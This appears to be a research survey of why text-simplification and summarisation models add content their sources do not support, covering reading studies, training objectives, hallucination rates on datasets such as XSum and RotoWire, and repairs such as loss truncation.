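# Unsupported additions in text simplification and other source-based text generation

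## Simplifying a text and explaining it

Text simplification means rewriting a text so that more people can read and understand it. *A survey of research on text simplification* (2014) gives the term a narrow and a broad sense. The narrow sense is making the language less complex while keeping the information and meaning. The broad sense also includes dropping peripheral material, simplifying the content itself, and "elaborative modification", which means repeating things and spelling them out so that the key points are easier to find.

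Readers of simplified text include children, people with language impairments and emergent bilinguals, who are still learning a language besides their first (Wu, Sheffield and colleagues, *Elaborative Simplification as Implicit Questions Under Discussion*, 2023). Patients are another large group. *Roles of Health Literacy in Relation to Social Determinants of Health* (2024), a systematic review, describes clinic notes full of jargon that most patients cannot follow, and reports low health-literacy scores even among the highly educated. A simplified note would accompany the clinician's note, not replace it. Editing by hand gave the best results in the reviewed research, but it takes clinicians' time, which is the usual argument for automating it. *Reading bots* (2023) cites studies in which simplified text particularly helped learners with little English and children who read slowly, so weaker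 readers seem to gain most.

An editor who simplifies a news article for children mostly shortens sentences, replaces rare words with common ones, and removes details. But editors also add material. Srikanth and Li (2020), in *Elaborative Simplification*, give an example from a collection of professionally simplified news, an article about Egyptian mummies, some of which still have arteries. In the version for younger readers, the editor kept the word and added a sentence after it: "An artery is a tube that moves blood through the body." The original article has no such sentence, presumably because its adult readers did not need one.

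The editor added a sentence about the arteries because leaving them out would have lost the point of the passage, and calling them "tubes" would have made it vague. Srikanth and Li call this elaborative simplification. The added sentence is an elaboration, meaning that it defines, explains or clarifies something. It is also an unsupported addition, a statement that the source (the text someone is rewriting) neither states nor implies. This addition is true and useful, but a program doing the same task must find content outside the source, and it may find the wrong content.

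### What reading research found

Researchers on second-language reading were studying whether elaboration helps readers long before anyone tried to automate elaboration. They usually give one group of learners an original text and other groups altered versions, then test everyone on the content.

In *The Effects of Linguistic Simplification and Elaborative Modifications on L2 Comprehension* (1987), Parker and Chaudron tested 43 students learning English as a second language (L2) in Hawaii. They made two versions of a magazine article on how people become experts. One kept the article's repetitions and its devices for highlighting new information and added more of both, while the other had none. For example, the plain version read "Skill performance depends most importantly on the knowledge base", and the elaborated one began "The most important point is that". The students read a section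 at a time and then filled in words missing from it. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly. Parker and Chaudron suspected that the article was too hard for these students, who got about half the blanks right, and that filling in blanks was a poor test of the changes. With about twenty readers in each group, the study could have detected only a large effect.

Ross, Long and Yano (1991) ran a much bigger experiment, described in *Simplification or Elaboration?* and later in a journal article, *The Effects of Simplified and Elaborated Texts on Foreign Language Reading Comprehension* (Yano and colleagues, 1994). 483 Japanese college students read thirteen English passages in original, simplified or elaborated form and answered 30 multiple-choice questions. Four experts sorted the questions into three types: replication (finding a stated fact), synthesis (connecting several stated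 facts) and inference (drawing a conclusion). Only 14 questions remained after the sorting. The scores below are adjusted for the students' knowledge of English grammar.

| Version | Total words | US school grade level | All questions (30) | Replication (8) | Synthesis (4) | Inference (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,563 | 12.8 | 18.33 | 4.80 | 3.16 | 0.48 |
| Simplified | 1,614 | 7.5 | 19.48 | 5.49 | 3.29 | 0.51 |
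| Elaborated | 2,458 | 14.0 | 18.88 | 5.28 | 3.10 | 0.66 |

Students who read the simplified texts scored significantly higher over all the questions than those who read the originals. Scores for the elaborated texts did not differ significantly from either. Ross and colleagues point out that the elaborated versions were more than 50% longer than the originals and harder by the usual readability formulas, while every group had the same 70 minutes. Both altered versions helped students answer questions about stated facts. Readers of the elaborated version scored highest on inference, which is the result people tend to remember, but it rests on two questions. Each had four options, so a student who guessed at both would average 0.5 correct, about what readers of the original and simplified texts scored.

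Wu and colleagues cite these two experiments as having "established the benefit" of elaboration for second-language readers, which is more than either found. Better support comes from the sixteen earlier studies of listening and reading that Ross and colleagues review, in which comprehension consistently improved when elaboration was present. However, several of those studies combined elaboration with simpler grammar or slower speech, so it is hard to say which change helped. Crossley, Yang and McNamara, in *What's so simple about simplified texts?*, similarly complain that many comparisons of simplified with authentic texts did not control for linguistic differences between the versions.

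In this research, "elaboration" mostly means restatement, which is a different kind of help from a definition of "artery". One of the thirteen passages describes catfish that have "gills for use under water and lungs for use on land". The elaborated version has gills "like other fish" and lungs "like people", which are small additions of fact, but most of its extra length comes from saying the same things more fully. Since people wrote all these elaborations with care, we cannot learn from the experiments how a wrong one affects a reader.

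### Systems that looked up definitions

Before neural networks, programs that tried to give explanations explained only individual words. They identified difficult words, then retrieved something easier from a stored resource. The program in *User Evaluation of the Effects of a Text Simplification Algorithm* used word frequencies from a trillion words of web pages, treated any word rarer than the 5,000th most common as difficult, and presented easier alternatives.

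Wu and colleagues name three earlier systems that retrieved definitions. The oldest is SimText, a program for medical literature. Damay, Lojico and colleagues (2006) report in *SimText* that it raised the score on Flesch Reading Ease, a readability formula, by an average of 49.33% over twelve collections of text. Ong, Damay and colleagues (2007) report in *Simplifying Text in Medical Literature* that only 70% of the output scored as easier than the sentence it came from. The formula is based on words per sentence and syllables per word, so it cannot measure how good an explanation is. Kandula and colleagues built the second system in 2010 for health information. It replaced hard terms with easier synonyms or with related terms.

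The third has the best evidence about readers. In *Sense-Specific Lexical Information for Reading Assistance*, Eom, Dickinson and Sachs (2012) left the text unchanged and showed a dictionary definition with examples when a reader clicked on a word. Most words have several meanings, so the program had to pick the one that fitted. The study divided 60 learners of English in Seoul into four groups. One saw the right meaning, chosen by hand, one saw the meaning the program chose, one saw every meaning in the dictionary, and one had no help. On a test of 20 words, all four groups began at about 11. The group with hand-picked meanings ended at 15.9, the group with the program's choices at 15.5, the group with every meaning at 13.5 and the unaided group at 11.3. Effects on comprehension were smaller. The unaided group scored 79%, the group with the program's choices 88% and the group with hand-picked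 meanings 85%. Only the difference between 79% and 88% was statistically significant.

The program chose the wrong meaning for 9 of the 20 words. In a sentence about retail chains, it defined a chain as a group of things "arranged in a line". These errors provide rare direct evidence of how a wrong explanation affects readers. When learners clicked on a word they had got wrong in the pretest, they got it right afterwards in 32 of 42 cases if the program had shown the correct meaning, and in 9 of 18 if it had not. Learners who already knew a word mostly still knew it after seeing the wrong definition. The numbers are small, but the main harm of a wrong definition seems to be a missed chance to learn the word. The harm may be greater in other kinds of text. A language learner can often tell from the sentence that a definition does not fit, but a patient reading about a drug may be unable to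 tell that an explanation is wrong.

Even if the right definitions are always chosen, a dictionary can only explain what words mean. Wu and colleagues quote a children's article about a man who walks on tightropes hundreds of feet up between buildings. The editor added that there are no nets to catch him if he falls. No word in the passage needed defining, and a dictionary entry for "tightrope" would not have included this fact about his performances. Editors also add causes, examples and consequences, which a glossary does not provide for particular events. Van den Bercken, Sips and Lofi (2019), in *Evaluating Neural Text Simplification in the Medical Domain*, still described earlier work on medical text as mostly confined to terminology.

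### How a neural model writes

Neural systems no longer use a dictionary. Wu and colleagues describe a common approach that treats simplification as translation from complex English into simple English, which an encoder-decoder model learns from examples.

Such a model has two parts. The encoder reads the whole source, *x*, and turns it into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), roughly one per word. The decoder writes the output, *y*, one word at a time. (Strictly, these models work in tokens, which can be pieces of words.) At each step the decoder takes in the encoder's vectors and the words already written, and assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its words:

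p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1}, x)

The final factor belongs to a marker that ends the text.

Developers train the model on pairs of a source and a reference, which is the version a human wrote. The model receives the source and the opening words of the reference, and computes probabilities for the next word. Training then makes the word the human used more probable. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log p(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}, x) over every word of every reference, including words that correspond to nothing in the source. If the mummy article is among the pairs, training raises the probability of "tube" after "An artery is a" just as it raises the probability of words that paraphrase the original. This training is end-to-end, meaning that the model goes straight from source to output, and no separate step decides whether a passage needs explaining or what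 the explanation should be.

Once trained, the model still needs a rule for turning probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at every step, which is fast but can produce a poor sentence. Suppose that after "An artery is a" the model gives "large" a probability of 0.5 and "blood" 0.4, that the best word after "large" is "tube" at 0.3, and that the best word after "blood" is "vessel" at 0.9. Greedy decoding writes "large tube", which has a joint probability of 0.15, and misses "blood vessel", which has 0.36. Beam search avoids this by keeping several partial outputs (two would be enough here) and extending all of them before it discards any. Sampling draws the next word at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same source can yield different outputs. A common variant, top-k sampling, draws only from the k most probable words to exclude very unlikely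 ones. The choice of rule affects how varied and how risky the text is, but it does not add a check on content, because a word's probability reflects what usually followed in training and not whether the source supports the resulting statement.

Much of the later evidence comes from decoder-only language models, such as OpenAI's GPT models. These have no separate encoder, so the instruction, the source and the output so far form a single sequence, and the model predicts how it continues. The formula above still holds if *x* stands for everything in the prompt. The larger difference is in training, because developers first train a decoder-only model to predict the next word in a very large body of general text, without paired sources and references, and then usually tune it to follow instructions. By the time it receives an article on mummies, it has processed many sentences about arteries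 and can define them without help from the article. A model trained only on simplification pairs has far less to draw on, but developers also pretrain many encoder-decoder models on general text, so the difference is one of degree.

### Faithful and factual

An output is faithful if the source supports everything in it. It is factual if it is true, whether or not the source contains it. Researchers call failures of faithfulness "hallucinations" and often divide them into two types. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict or distort the source, while extrinsic hallucinations add something that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

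This example uses an invented source sentence, which we assume is true: "Some of the mummies still have arteries, and scans can show whether those arteries had hardened." A model might write any of the following.

| Output | Relation to the source | Faithful | Factual | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans can show if a mummy's arteries had become hard. | Supported | Yes | Yes | None |
| None of the mummies has any arteries left. | Contradictory | No | No | Intrinsic hallucination |
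| An artery is a tube that moves blood through the body. | Unsupported | No | Yes | Extrinsic hallucination |
| An artery is a bone that protects the heart. | Unsupported | No | No | Extrinsic hallucination |

A simplification can also be faithful but false when the source is wrong, as with the claim about lungs in the catfish passage. The walking catfish, the kind that crosses roads, has no lungs and breathes air with branched organs in its gill chambers. A simplification that repeats the claim is faithful to the source. Correcting the claim would make the simplification factual, but the correction would be an intrinsic hallucination by the definition above.

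The last two rows of the table show a problem for elaboration. The sentence that a professional editor chose to write for children and the nonsensical one about a bone are both labeled extrinsic hallucinations. A system that avoids all extrinsic hallucinations therefore cannot explain what an artery is unless the source already does.

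## Why encoder-decoder models add unsupported content: causes found and tested, 2017–2022

A model adds unsupported content when something in its training has made that content probable. Researchers have looked for the cause in the references, the way a model trains on them, and the knowledge it brings from pretraining. They ran most of their tests on summarisation, machine translation and data-to-text generation, in which a model describes a table of data in prose. Neural simplification systems of the period used the same kind of encoder-decoder model and training objective, so the explanations should carry over to them, although the amounts may differ.

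### References that contain more than their sources

Training on references teaches a model how often editors add things, as a short derivation shows. Let q(y | x) be the probability that a human editor would write the reference y for the source x, and p(y | x) the probability that the model gives it. The model's average loss on x, called the cross-entropy, is

−Σ_y q(y | x) log p(y | x)

This sum equals the entropy of q, which training cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p is from q. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals q. The model that minimizes the sum therefore reproduces what editors do, including their additions. If 30% of the references editors would write for x contain an addition, this model gives a total probability of 0.30 to outputs with one.

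If 30% of training references add something to their source, a model that does so less often has a higher expected loss. Let *a* be the probability that the model adds something. Its expected loss on that choice is −0.3 log a − 0.7 log(1 − a), which is 0.61 when *a* is 0.30, 0.93 when *a* is 0.05, and infinite when the model never adds anything. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, trace much unfaithful text to this property of the objective, which they call log loss. Even a few faulty references can strongly affect a model, because giving any of them a probability of zero makes the whole loss infinite.

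The rate of additions also depends on anything else the model can observe, such as a requested length. Suppose a collection has 20 long references and 80 short ones, and 15 of each kind contain an addition. Additions then appear in 30% of all references but 75% of the long ones. If a model trains on these pairs with length labels and learns the rates exactly, its expected rate of additions is 30% when no length is requested. The rate rises to 75% when a user asks for a long output, even if the source is the same.

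Those figures assume that the system samples its output. With greedy decoding, the system can end up adding content every time or never. Suppose that every addition begins with the same word, and that at the end of a long summary the model gives this word a probability of 0.75 and the end-of-text marker 0.25. Greedy decoding would then always add something, but it would never do so if the word's probability were 0.30 and the marker's 0.70.

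Models learn how often to add something more easily than they learn what to add. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, give an example from a dataset that pairs abstracts of Cochrane reviews (systematic reviews of medical research) with plain-language summaries. Some summaries contain the phrase "The evidence is current to" and a date that the abstract does not mention. Models trained on the dataset learn to write the phrase but complete it with the wrong date.

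More training on the same pairs would not fix this. Suppose, again hypothetically, that any of twelve months is equally likely given the abstract. The model minimizes its loss by giving each month a probability of one in twelve, so the month it writes will be wrong eleven times in twelve. If 30% of outputs include the phrase, 27.5% of outputs will contain a false date. The model can learn the phrase's wording well because it hardly varies, but the source gives no clue to the date, which is the only informative part.

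### Basketball reports and BBC summaries

*Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) provided early evidence of how often neural models' output fails to match their source data. Its RotoWire collection has about 4,900 professionally written reports on basketball games, averaging 337 words, each paired with a table of about 628 statistics. To check the neural models' reports, Wiseman and colleagues trained another program to extract statements, such as the number of points a team scored, and compared these with the table. The extracted statements matched the table 92% of the time in the human reports and 47% to 71% of the time in the neural models' reports. The best model determined at each word whether to copy a value from the table.

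One generated report described the Houston Rockets as winning "in front of their home crowd", although its first sentence described them as losing in Salt Lake City. The table contains no information about a crowd. Wiseman and colleagues suggest that the model produced the phrase simply because it was probable, given the language the model had learned.

Their check probably misses phrases like this one, because it covers only statistics. They also tried a simple program that put numbers into fixed sentences, and 99% of its statements matched the table. But every report it produced ended by saying that one team would next play at home against the Dallas Mavericks, which must have been false for nearly every game. The 47% and 71% are therefore evidence about wrong numbers, but only weak evidence about invented context.

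Wiseman and colleagues also trained models on about 10,900 reports by fans, who often digressed from the statistics. Even the best model scored only 1.78 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the reference on a scale of 0 to 100, while the best model on RotoWire scored above 14. The gap is consistent with the argument about references, but the fans' reports were also longer and more informal, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the digressions.

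*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) reported a closer test, using XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Each summary is the sentence a journalist wrote to introduce the article, so it often contains facts that the rest of the article does not repeat. For each of 500 articles, annotators examined the journalist's sentence and summaries from four models. The table gives the percentage of summaries in which all three annotators marked at least one word as a hallucination. Its last column gives the percentage that were either faithful or judged true by all three annotators despite an addition or distortion.

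| Summaries from | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGen, a recurrent network that can copy words | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 27.3 |
| TConvS2S, a convolutional network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 26.9 |
| TranS2S, a transformer without pretraining | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 25.3 |
| BERTS2S, a transformer with pretraining | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 34.7 |
| Journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | Not assessed |

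The models added to or contradicted the article in 73% to 79% of their summaries, and the journalists did so in 77%, roughly as the derivation predicts. They differed much more in whether the additions were true, although Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' sentences were factual and did not check them. For BERTS2S, the best model, they classed over 90% of hallucinations as erroneous. This count is strict, because a summary passed only if all three annotators found it true, but a more lenient one would still leave a large difference. The models had learned how often BBC journalists add something, but they had no access to what the journalists knew.

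The references do not explain everything in the table. Intrinsic hallucinations, which distort the article, appear in 17% to 20% of the models' summaries but only 7% of the journalists'. Maynez and colleagues attribute this to the models' weak understanding of whole documents. They accept additions that are true and improve the summary. For one article about the London mayoral election, the journalist and a version of GPT both added the correct year, 2016, which the article left out, but the GPT summary also invented a politician called "Zac Goldwin".

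### Correcting the training data

If the references cause the errors, a model trained on better pairs should make fewer of them. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) tested this on short restaurant descriptions in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*. Each source lists a restaurant's attributes, such as its name, food and price range, and crowd workers wrote the references. In up to 40% of the pairs, the reference omitted or added information. The researchers kept the references and used a script to change the sources to match. For example, when a worker had written "city centre" for a restaurant listed as "riverside", the script changed the source to "city centre".

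The error rate was the number of added, missing and wrong attributes as a percentage of all attributes. An ordinary encoder-decoder model had an error rate of 15.94% with the original data and 0.97% with the corrected data. In a version with a component that picks the candidate output closest to the source, the correction lowered the rate from 4.27% to 0.12%, a reduction of 97%. About a fifth of 200 pairs corrected by the script still contained a mistake, so even rough cleaning can help a lot. Cleaning helped less with a different network, which used gates to track what it had already mentioned and only improved from 31.5% to 29.4%.

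This result is mostly about omissions. Of the 15.94%, missing attributes made up 15.77 points and added ones 0.06. Correcting only the pairs with added information lowered the rate to 13.09%, while correcting only those with missing information lowered it to 2.61%. Dušek and colleagues therefore have good evidence that a model picks up the faults of its training pairs, but little evidence about additions, since the model made almost none before the corrections.

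### Skipping the examples that a model finds hardest

Correcting pairs is practical when the source is a list of eight attributes, but much harder when it is an article. Kang and Hashimoto proposed using the model's own loss to identify the bad references. They classified 300 headlines from Gigaword, a collection that pairs the opening of a news story with its headline, and found that 35% contained a fact missing from the text. For example, a headline about a Microsoft product included the word "Thursday", which was not in the text. The average loss was 34.3 for headlines with new facts and 20.5 for the others. More than 80% of headlines with a loss above 40 had new facts.

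Kang and Hashimoto's method, loss truncation, starts with ordinary training on all the data, because early losses don't reliably show which examples are bad and because the model can learn grammar even from a reference with an unsupported fact. After that, training skips the fraction *c* of examples with the highest loss, using a running estimate of the cutoff. For Gigaword, they set *c* to 0.6, so training skipped the 60% of headlines with the highest loss, far more than the 35% with new facts.

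When generating headlines, they also sampled many candidates and chose at random from the most probable tenth. Crowd workers then rated how much of each headline's information appeared in the article. Truncation combined with this sampling method scored 3.79, ordinary training with beam search 3.51, and ordinary training with sampling 2.96. These scores don't separate the effect of truncation from that of choosing among candidates. Human-written headlines scored 3.63, below the new method, presumably because a third of them contained information that was not in the article.

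Flores and Cohan tested loss truncation on simplification data and found why it often falls short. The method skips training examples with high loss, assuming that references with unsupported content have higher loss than others. Before a model had trained on a collection, they found no significant difference between the two groups. After one pass through the data, the difference was real but small, and the groups overlapped too much for any single cutoff to separate them. Ordinary words make up most of a sentence and dominate its loss. The difference was clearer for entities, such as names, dates and numbers. In the Cochrane data, unsupported entities had an average loss of 1.59 after one pass, compared with 0.33 for supported entities. Flores and Cohan therefore built a version that uses only the loss on entities to decide which examples to skip.

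They compared both versions with two simpler cleaning methods, which deleted either any reference sentence that contained an unsupported entity or the whole pair. The table shows the percentage of outputs with at least one unsupported entity. Cochrane, MedEasi and ASSET are simplification collections, and the other two contain news summaries.

| Collection | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | Truncation by entities | Sentences deleted | Pairs dropped |
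|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 69.3 | 42.7 | 20.6 | 42.1 | 37.1 |
| MedEasi | 35.7 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| ASSET | 17.0 | 14.2 | 6.9 | 12.8 | 22.3 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 68.1 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 32.0 | 66.7 |
| XSum | 76.9 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 70.0 | 69.3 |

Changing what the model learns from changes how much it adds, which supports the explanation based on references. But no repair works best everywhere, and some have serious drawbacks. On Cochrane, truncation by entities cut the rate of unsupported names and dates from 69% to 21%, but the outputs were not better in every respect. Their overlap with the references (ROUGE-L) fell from 44.7 to 21.8, and their score on an automatic measure of faithfulness fell from 0.546 to 0.446. Dropping pairs left only 245 of the 3,568 Cochrane examples.

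In the XSum row, the model still produced an unsupported entity in about 70% of its summaries, even after training only on references without any. Earlier training may explain this. All the models in this table started from a version of BART, a pretrained encoder-decoder model, that had already been trained on XSum. It had learned the journalists' habit of adding unsupported details, and further training on clean data may not have erased it. The result therefore may not mean that references matter less than Maynez and colleagues' figures imply. A model that had never been trained on the original references would have made a better test.

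### Labelling the amount of unsupported content

Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, kept all the training data but labeled each pair by how much unsupported content it had. The experiments used WikiBio, which pairs the table of facts from a Wikipedia biography (the source) with a sentence from the article (the reference). Earlier research had found extra information in 62% of these references. Filippova scored every pair for unsupported content, sorted the pairs by score into five equal groups, and put a tag for the group at the start of each source. After training, adding the cleanest group's tag to a source is meant to make the model produce a sentence like the references in that group.

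The simpler of two scoring methods compares words. If W_x is the set of words in the source and W_y the set in the reference, the score is

1 − |W_y ∩ W_x| / |W_y|

which is the share of the reference's words that the source lacks. A reference with ten different words, seven of them in the source, would score 0.3. The weakness is that this also counts paraphrases and obvious inferences as unsupported.

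The other method uses two models, one given the source and one trained only on the references. Suppose the table lists someone's profession as writer but gives no nationality, and the reference reads "a french writer". After "a", the model with the source gives "writer" a high probability. The model without it spreads its probability over many continuations, including nationalities, so it gives "french" a higher probability than the first model does. The method counts a word as unsupported when the model with the source predicts a different word and gives the actual one a lower probability than the other model does. The score is the share of such words in the reference.

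For 200 tables, human raters judged 51% of the ordinary model's sentences fully faithful, compared with 76% for the model with word-overlap tags and 66% for the one with two-model tags. The sentences covered an average of 4.5, 4.3 and 4.5 facts from the table, respectively, so the tagged models were more faithful with little change in coverage. Training only on the cleanest fifth of the data gave worse results on automatic measures of coverage, which suggests that the noisy pairs were still useful.

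Length may explain part of the improvement. Filippova expects longer sentences to contain more hallucinations, and notes that the lowest word-overlap tag may have gone mostly to the shortest references. A model given this tag might have learned to be brief as well as faithful. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021) objects that one tag for a whole example is too coarse, because references diverge from their sources at particular words. This would matter even more for simplification, where an article with thirty faithful sentences and one added definition would get a single tag.

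### Whether the repairs also remove explanations

None of these experiments measured whether the models stopped adding useful information. Kang and Hashimoto's workers rated whether the article contained the information in a headline, so a correct "Thursday" missing from the article would have lowered the score just as an incorrect one would. The WikiBio judges were slightly more lenient and accepted facts that a non-expert could infer from the table. A true and helpful addition from outside the source could not improve a model's rating in either case.

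Loss truncation seems the most likely to remove explanations. Kang and Hashimoto acknowledge that it steers a model towards titles that are easy to predict from the text, and an editor's choice of which words to explain is hard to predict. Flores and Cohan also define the loss as a sum over all the words of the reference, so every added sentence increases it. The method would therefore tend to skip the simplified articles with the most elaborations, however good those elaborations are.

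Filtering by entities, by contrast, would probably keep "An artery is a tube that moves blood through the body", which contains no name, date or number, but would remove a sentence that explained who a politician was or when a war took place. It would also remove the Cochrane phrase about how current the evidence is, although its writers presumably knew the date and a patient might well want to know it. The model gets this phrase wrong only because it has no access to the date. Adding the date to the source, as Dušek and colleagues corrected their restaurant lists, would let the model learn the phrase and fill in the correct date.

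Filippova's tagging method discards no training examples, so in principle a user could raise the setting to get more additions. But the tags measure only how much of a reference the source fails to support, not whether the unsupported content is true or helpful. A user who raised the setting would therefore be requesting more definitions, invented dates and stray remarks all at once. Separating these requires another signal, which later systems try to get from plans that fix the content before the model starts to write.

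### A model that continues its own words

During training, a model always continues text written by humans. When it generates text, it continues its own output, which may already contain a mistake. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias because the model has been exposed only to human-written prefixes. It could make the model rely too heavily on the preceding words, so if the output starts to go wrong, the model may continue it fluently and ignore the source.

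Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German–English systems on medical texts and then tested them on legal and technical texts, film subtitles and the Koran. Bilingual annotators counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the German. They found hallucinations in 1% to 2% of the medical translations, compared with 33% to 35% of the others. One system translated a Koran passage telling readers not to listen to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", an instruction typical of medicine leaflets.

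To test whether exposure bias was responsible, Wang and Sennrich continued training with minimum risk training, a method that avoids it. The model generates four candidate translations of each source, and training makes a candidate more probable the closer it is to the reference. The method minimises Σ P(ỹ | x) Δ(ỹ, y), where ỹ is a candidate, P is its probability among the candidates, and Δ is its distance from the reference y. Because the model generates the candidates itself, it is trained to continue from its own words. On non-medical text, the hallucination rate fell from 35% to 29% in one system and from 33% to 26% in another. Both reductions were statistically significant, but most of the hallucinations remained, and Wang and Sennrich conclude only that exposure bias is partly responsible.

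To see how an output goes wrong, they compared the probabilities that the ordinary model gave to correct translations of non-medical texts and to random medical sentences of the same length. The model preferred the correct translation for the first few words, and from then on gave both about the same probability. A system that starts the wrong sentence therefore loses almost no probability by finishing it. This also helps explain why a wider search produced more hallucinations. For the stronger system, the share of hallucinations rose from 27% with greedy decoding to 33% when beam search kept four partial outputs and 39% when it kept fifty. A wrong beginning is more likely to survive when the system keeps more candidates. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) studies the same problem by measuring how much each predicted word depends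 on the source and how much on the words before it. It describes a simpler treatment, replacing a tenth of the words in the human prefix with random ones during training so that the model learns not to rely on the prefix completely.

For simplification, exposure bias probably matters most when a system trained on one kind of text, such as news for children, has to rewrite another, such as clinic notes. Elaborations also make it easy for a model to drift from the source, because it can complete a sentence that begins "An artery is a" without using the source at all. But minimum risk training would not prevent additions that come from the references, because it still rewards similarity to the reference. If an editor added a sentence, a candidate with a similar addition scores better.

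### What the model learned before it saw the source

Pretraining gives a model facts that the source does not contain, which can help or hurt. Maynez and colleagues tested two systems with similar architectures, TranS2S and BERTS2S, of which only BERTS2S starts from pretrained weights. Pretraining lowered the share of summaries with a hallucination from 79.3% to 73.1%. It also raised the share that were unfaithful but true from 4.6% to 7.8%, which suggests that the remaining additions were somewhat more reliable.

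*Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) tested a method that corrects a summary by replacing unsupported entities with ones from the source. When the source has no suitable replacement, the correction turns an unsupported statement into one that misrepresents the source. This happened most with the pretrained models BERTS2S and BART, which tended to follow associations learned in pretraining.

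Newer research examines what inside a language model determines whether its output follows the source text or knowledge stored during training. Following work by Sun and colleagues, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes two ways a model can lose information from its source. Some attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, copy material from the source but may fail to retain it as the model generates text. Feed-forward modules, which process each position separately and store much of the model's factual knowledge, may also overwrite what the heads have copied.

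*To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) adds causal evidence by intervening in the model. From examples with relevant and irrelevant contexts, it derives a vector that can push the model's internal state towards copying from the context or recalling from memory. Changing the internal state changes which source of information the model uses, so the choice must depend at least partly on that state. Copying was easier to induce than recall. This is encouraging for producing faithful output, but less so for producing explanations, because an explanation that is missing from the source has to come from memory.

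It is less clear how often models neglect a source. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, states that they often ignore context that conflicts with what they learned in pretraining. Yet in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, four of five models followed a single conflicting source in 94% to 100% of cases. The set-up may explain the difference, because nothing else in those prompts cued the competing fact. Context can also suppress what a model has learned. The same work cites an experiment in which six models disregarded a learned answer in over 60% of cases after reading a passage, even an irrelevant one. According to *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025), models underuse information that comes late in a source even when it agrees with what they have learned.

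Most of this recent evidence concerns large language models that answer factual questions, usually in tests of whether the model replaces a fact in the source with one learned in training. This helps explain why models distort the source. It is weaker evidence about why a model would keep the source's facts intact and add an unsupported sentence, which the comparison of references with outputs in XSum still explains better.

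### Facts recalled from memory

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examine a different failure, in which someone asks a model for a fact without giving it a source. They prove that a model will produce errors even if every statement in its training text is true. They show that a model that assigns sensible probabilities to statements can also be used to test whether a statement is valid, and that its error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate on that test.

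Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can know them only if it has seen them. A pretrained model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once to estimate how many had not been seen at all. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, a "fact" is any statement that the training documents could contain, whether or not it is true.

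The result applies to models that have only been pretrained, whose probabilities match the frequencies in their data. A system could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that later training discourages this, because most tests give no credit for it and a guess is sometimes right. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, develops this point and contrasts one-off details with regularities such as grammar, which models can learn without such errors.

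The failures in XSum and the Cochrane summaries have a different origin. Even when the references are true, training on them can lead a model to add content that its source does not support, because their writers drew on knowledge that is not in the model's input. The two lines of research also define hallucination differently. Kalai and colleagues use the term for plausible falsehoods, so they would not count a correct definition of "artery" as an error, while Maynez and colleagues would label it an extrinsic hallucination.

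Elaboration combines both problems, since the model has a source to rewrite but must recall the explanation from training. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom err on facts that appear often in training. The function of an artery is such a fact, but whether a particular tightrope walker uses a net may appear once or never. False statements should therefore be most likely in explanations tied to a particular document, which a dictionary also cannot supply. A model that lacks the fact could leave the explanation out, the equivalent of answering "I don't know", but end-to-end training penalises this whenever the editor included an explanation.

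## First attempts to generate explanations, 2020–2021

The sentence about arteries comes from *Elaborative Simplification*, in which Srikanth and Li collected 1,299 explanations that editors had added to news articles. Nobody had studied such additions on this scale before. They also tested whether a language model could write similar explanations. The model received a few sentences that an editor had already simplified and wrote the next one, always at a point where the editor had added an explanation. An end-to-end system has a harder job because it must also simplify the text and notice when a passage needs explaining.

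### Finding the sentences that editors added

The articles come from Newsela, a company that produces reading material for schools. *Problems in Current Text Simplification Research* (Xu, Callison-Burch and Napoles, 2015) describes a collection of 1,130 Newsela articles. Professional editors rewrote each article four times for children in different grades. The average article has 1,152 words in the original and 676 in the simplest version. The number of sentences grows from about 50 to 57 because the average sentence is half as long.

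Simple English Wikipedia, which most simplification research used at the time, would have been a poor place to look for additions. Its volunteers seldom rewrite a whole article from the main Wikipedia, so a sentence with no counterpart there may come from an article that someone wrote independently. Xu and colleagues inspected 200 sentence pairs from a popular Wikipedia collection and found that 17% did not match in meaning and another 33% were no simpler. Newsela's editors rewrite the original article, so a sentence without a match is more likely to be a deliberate addition.

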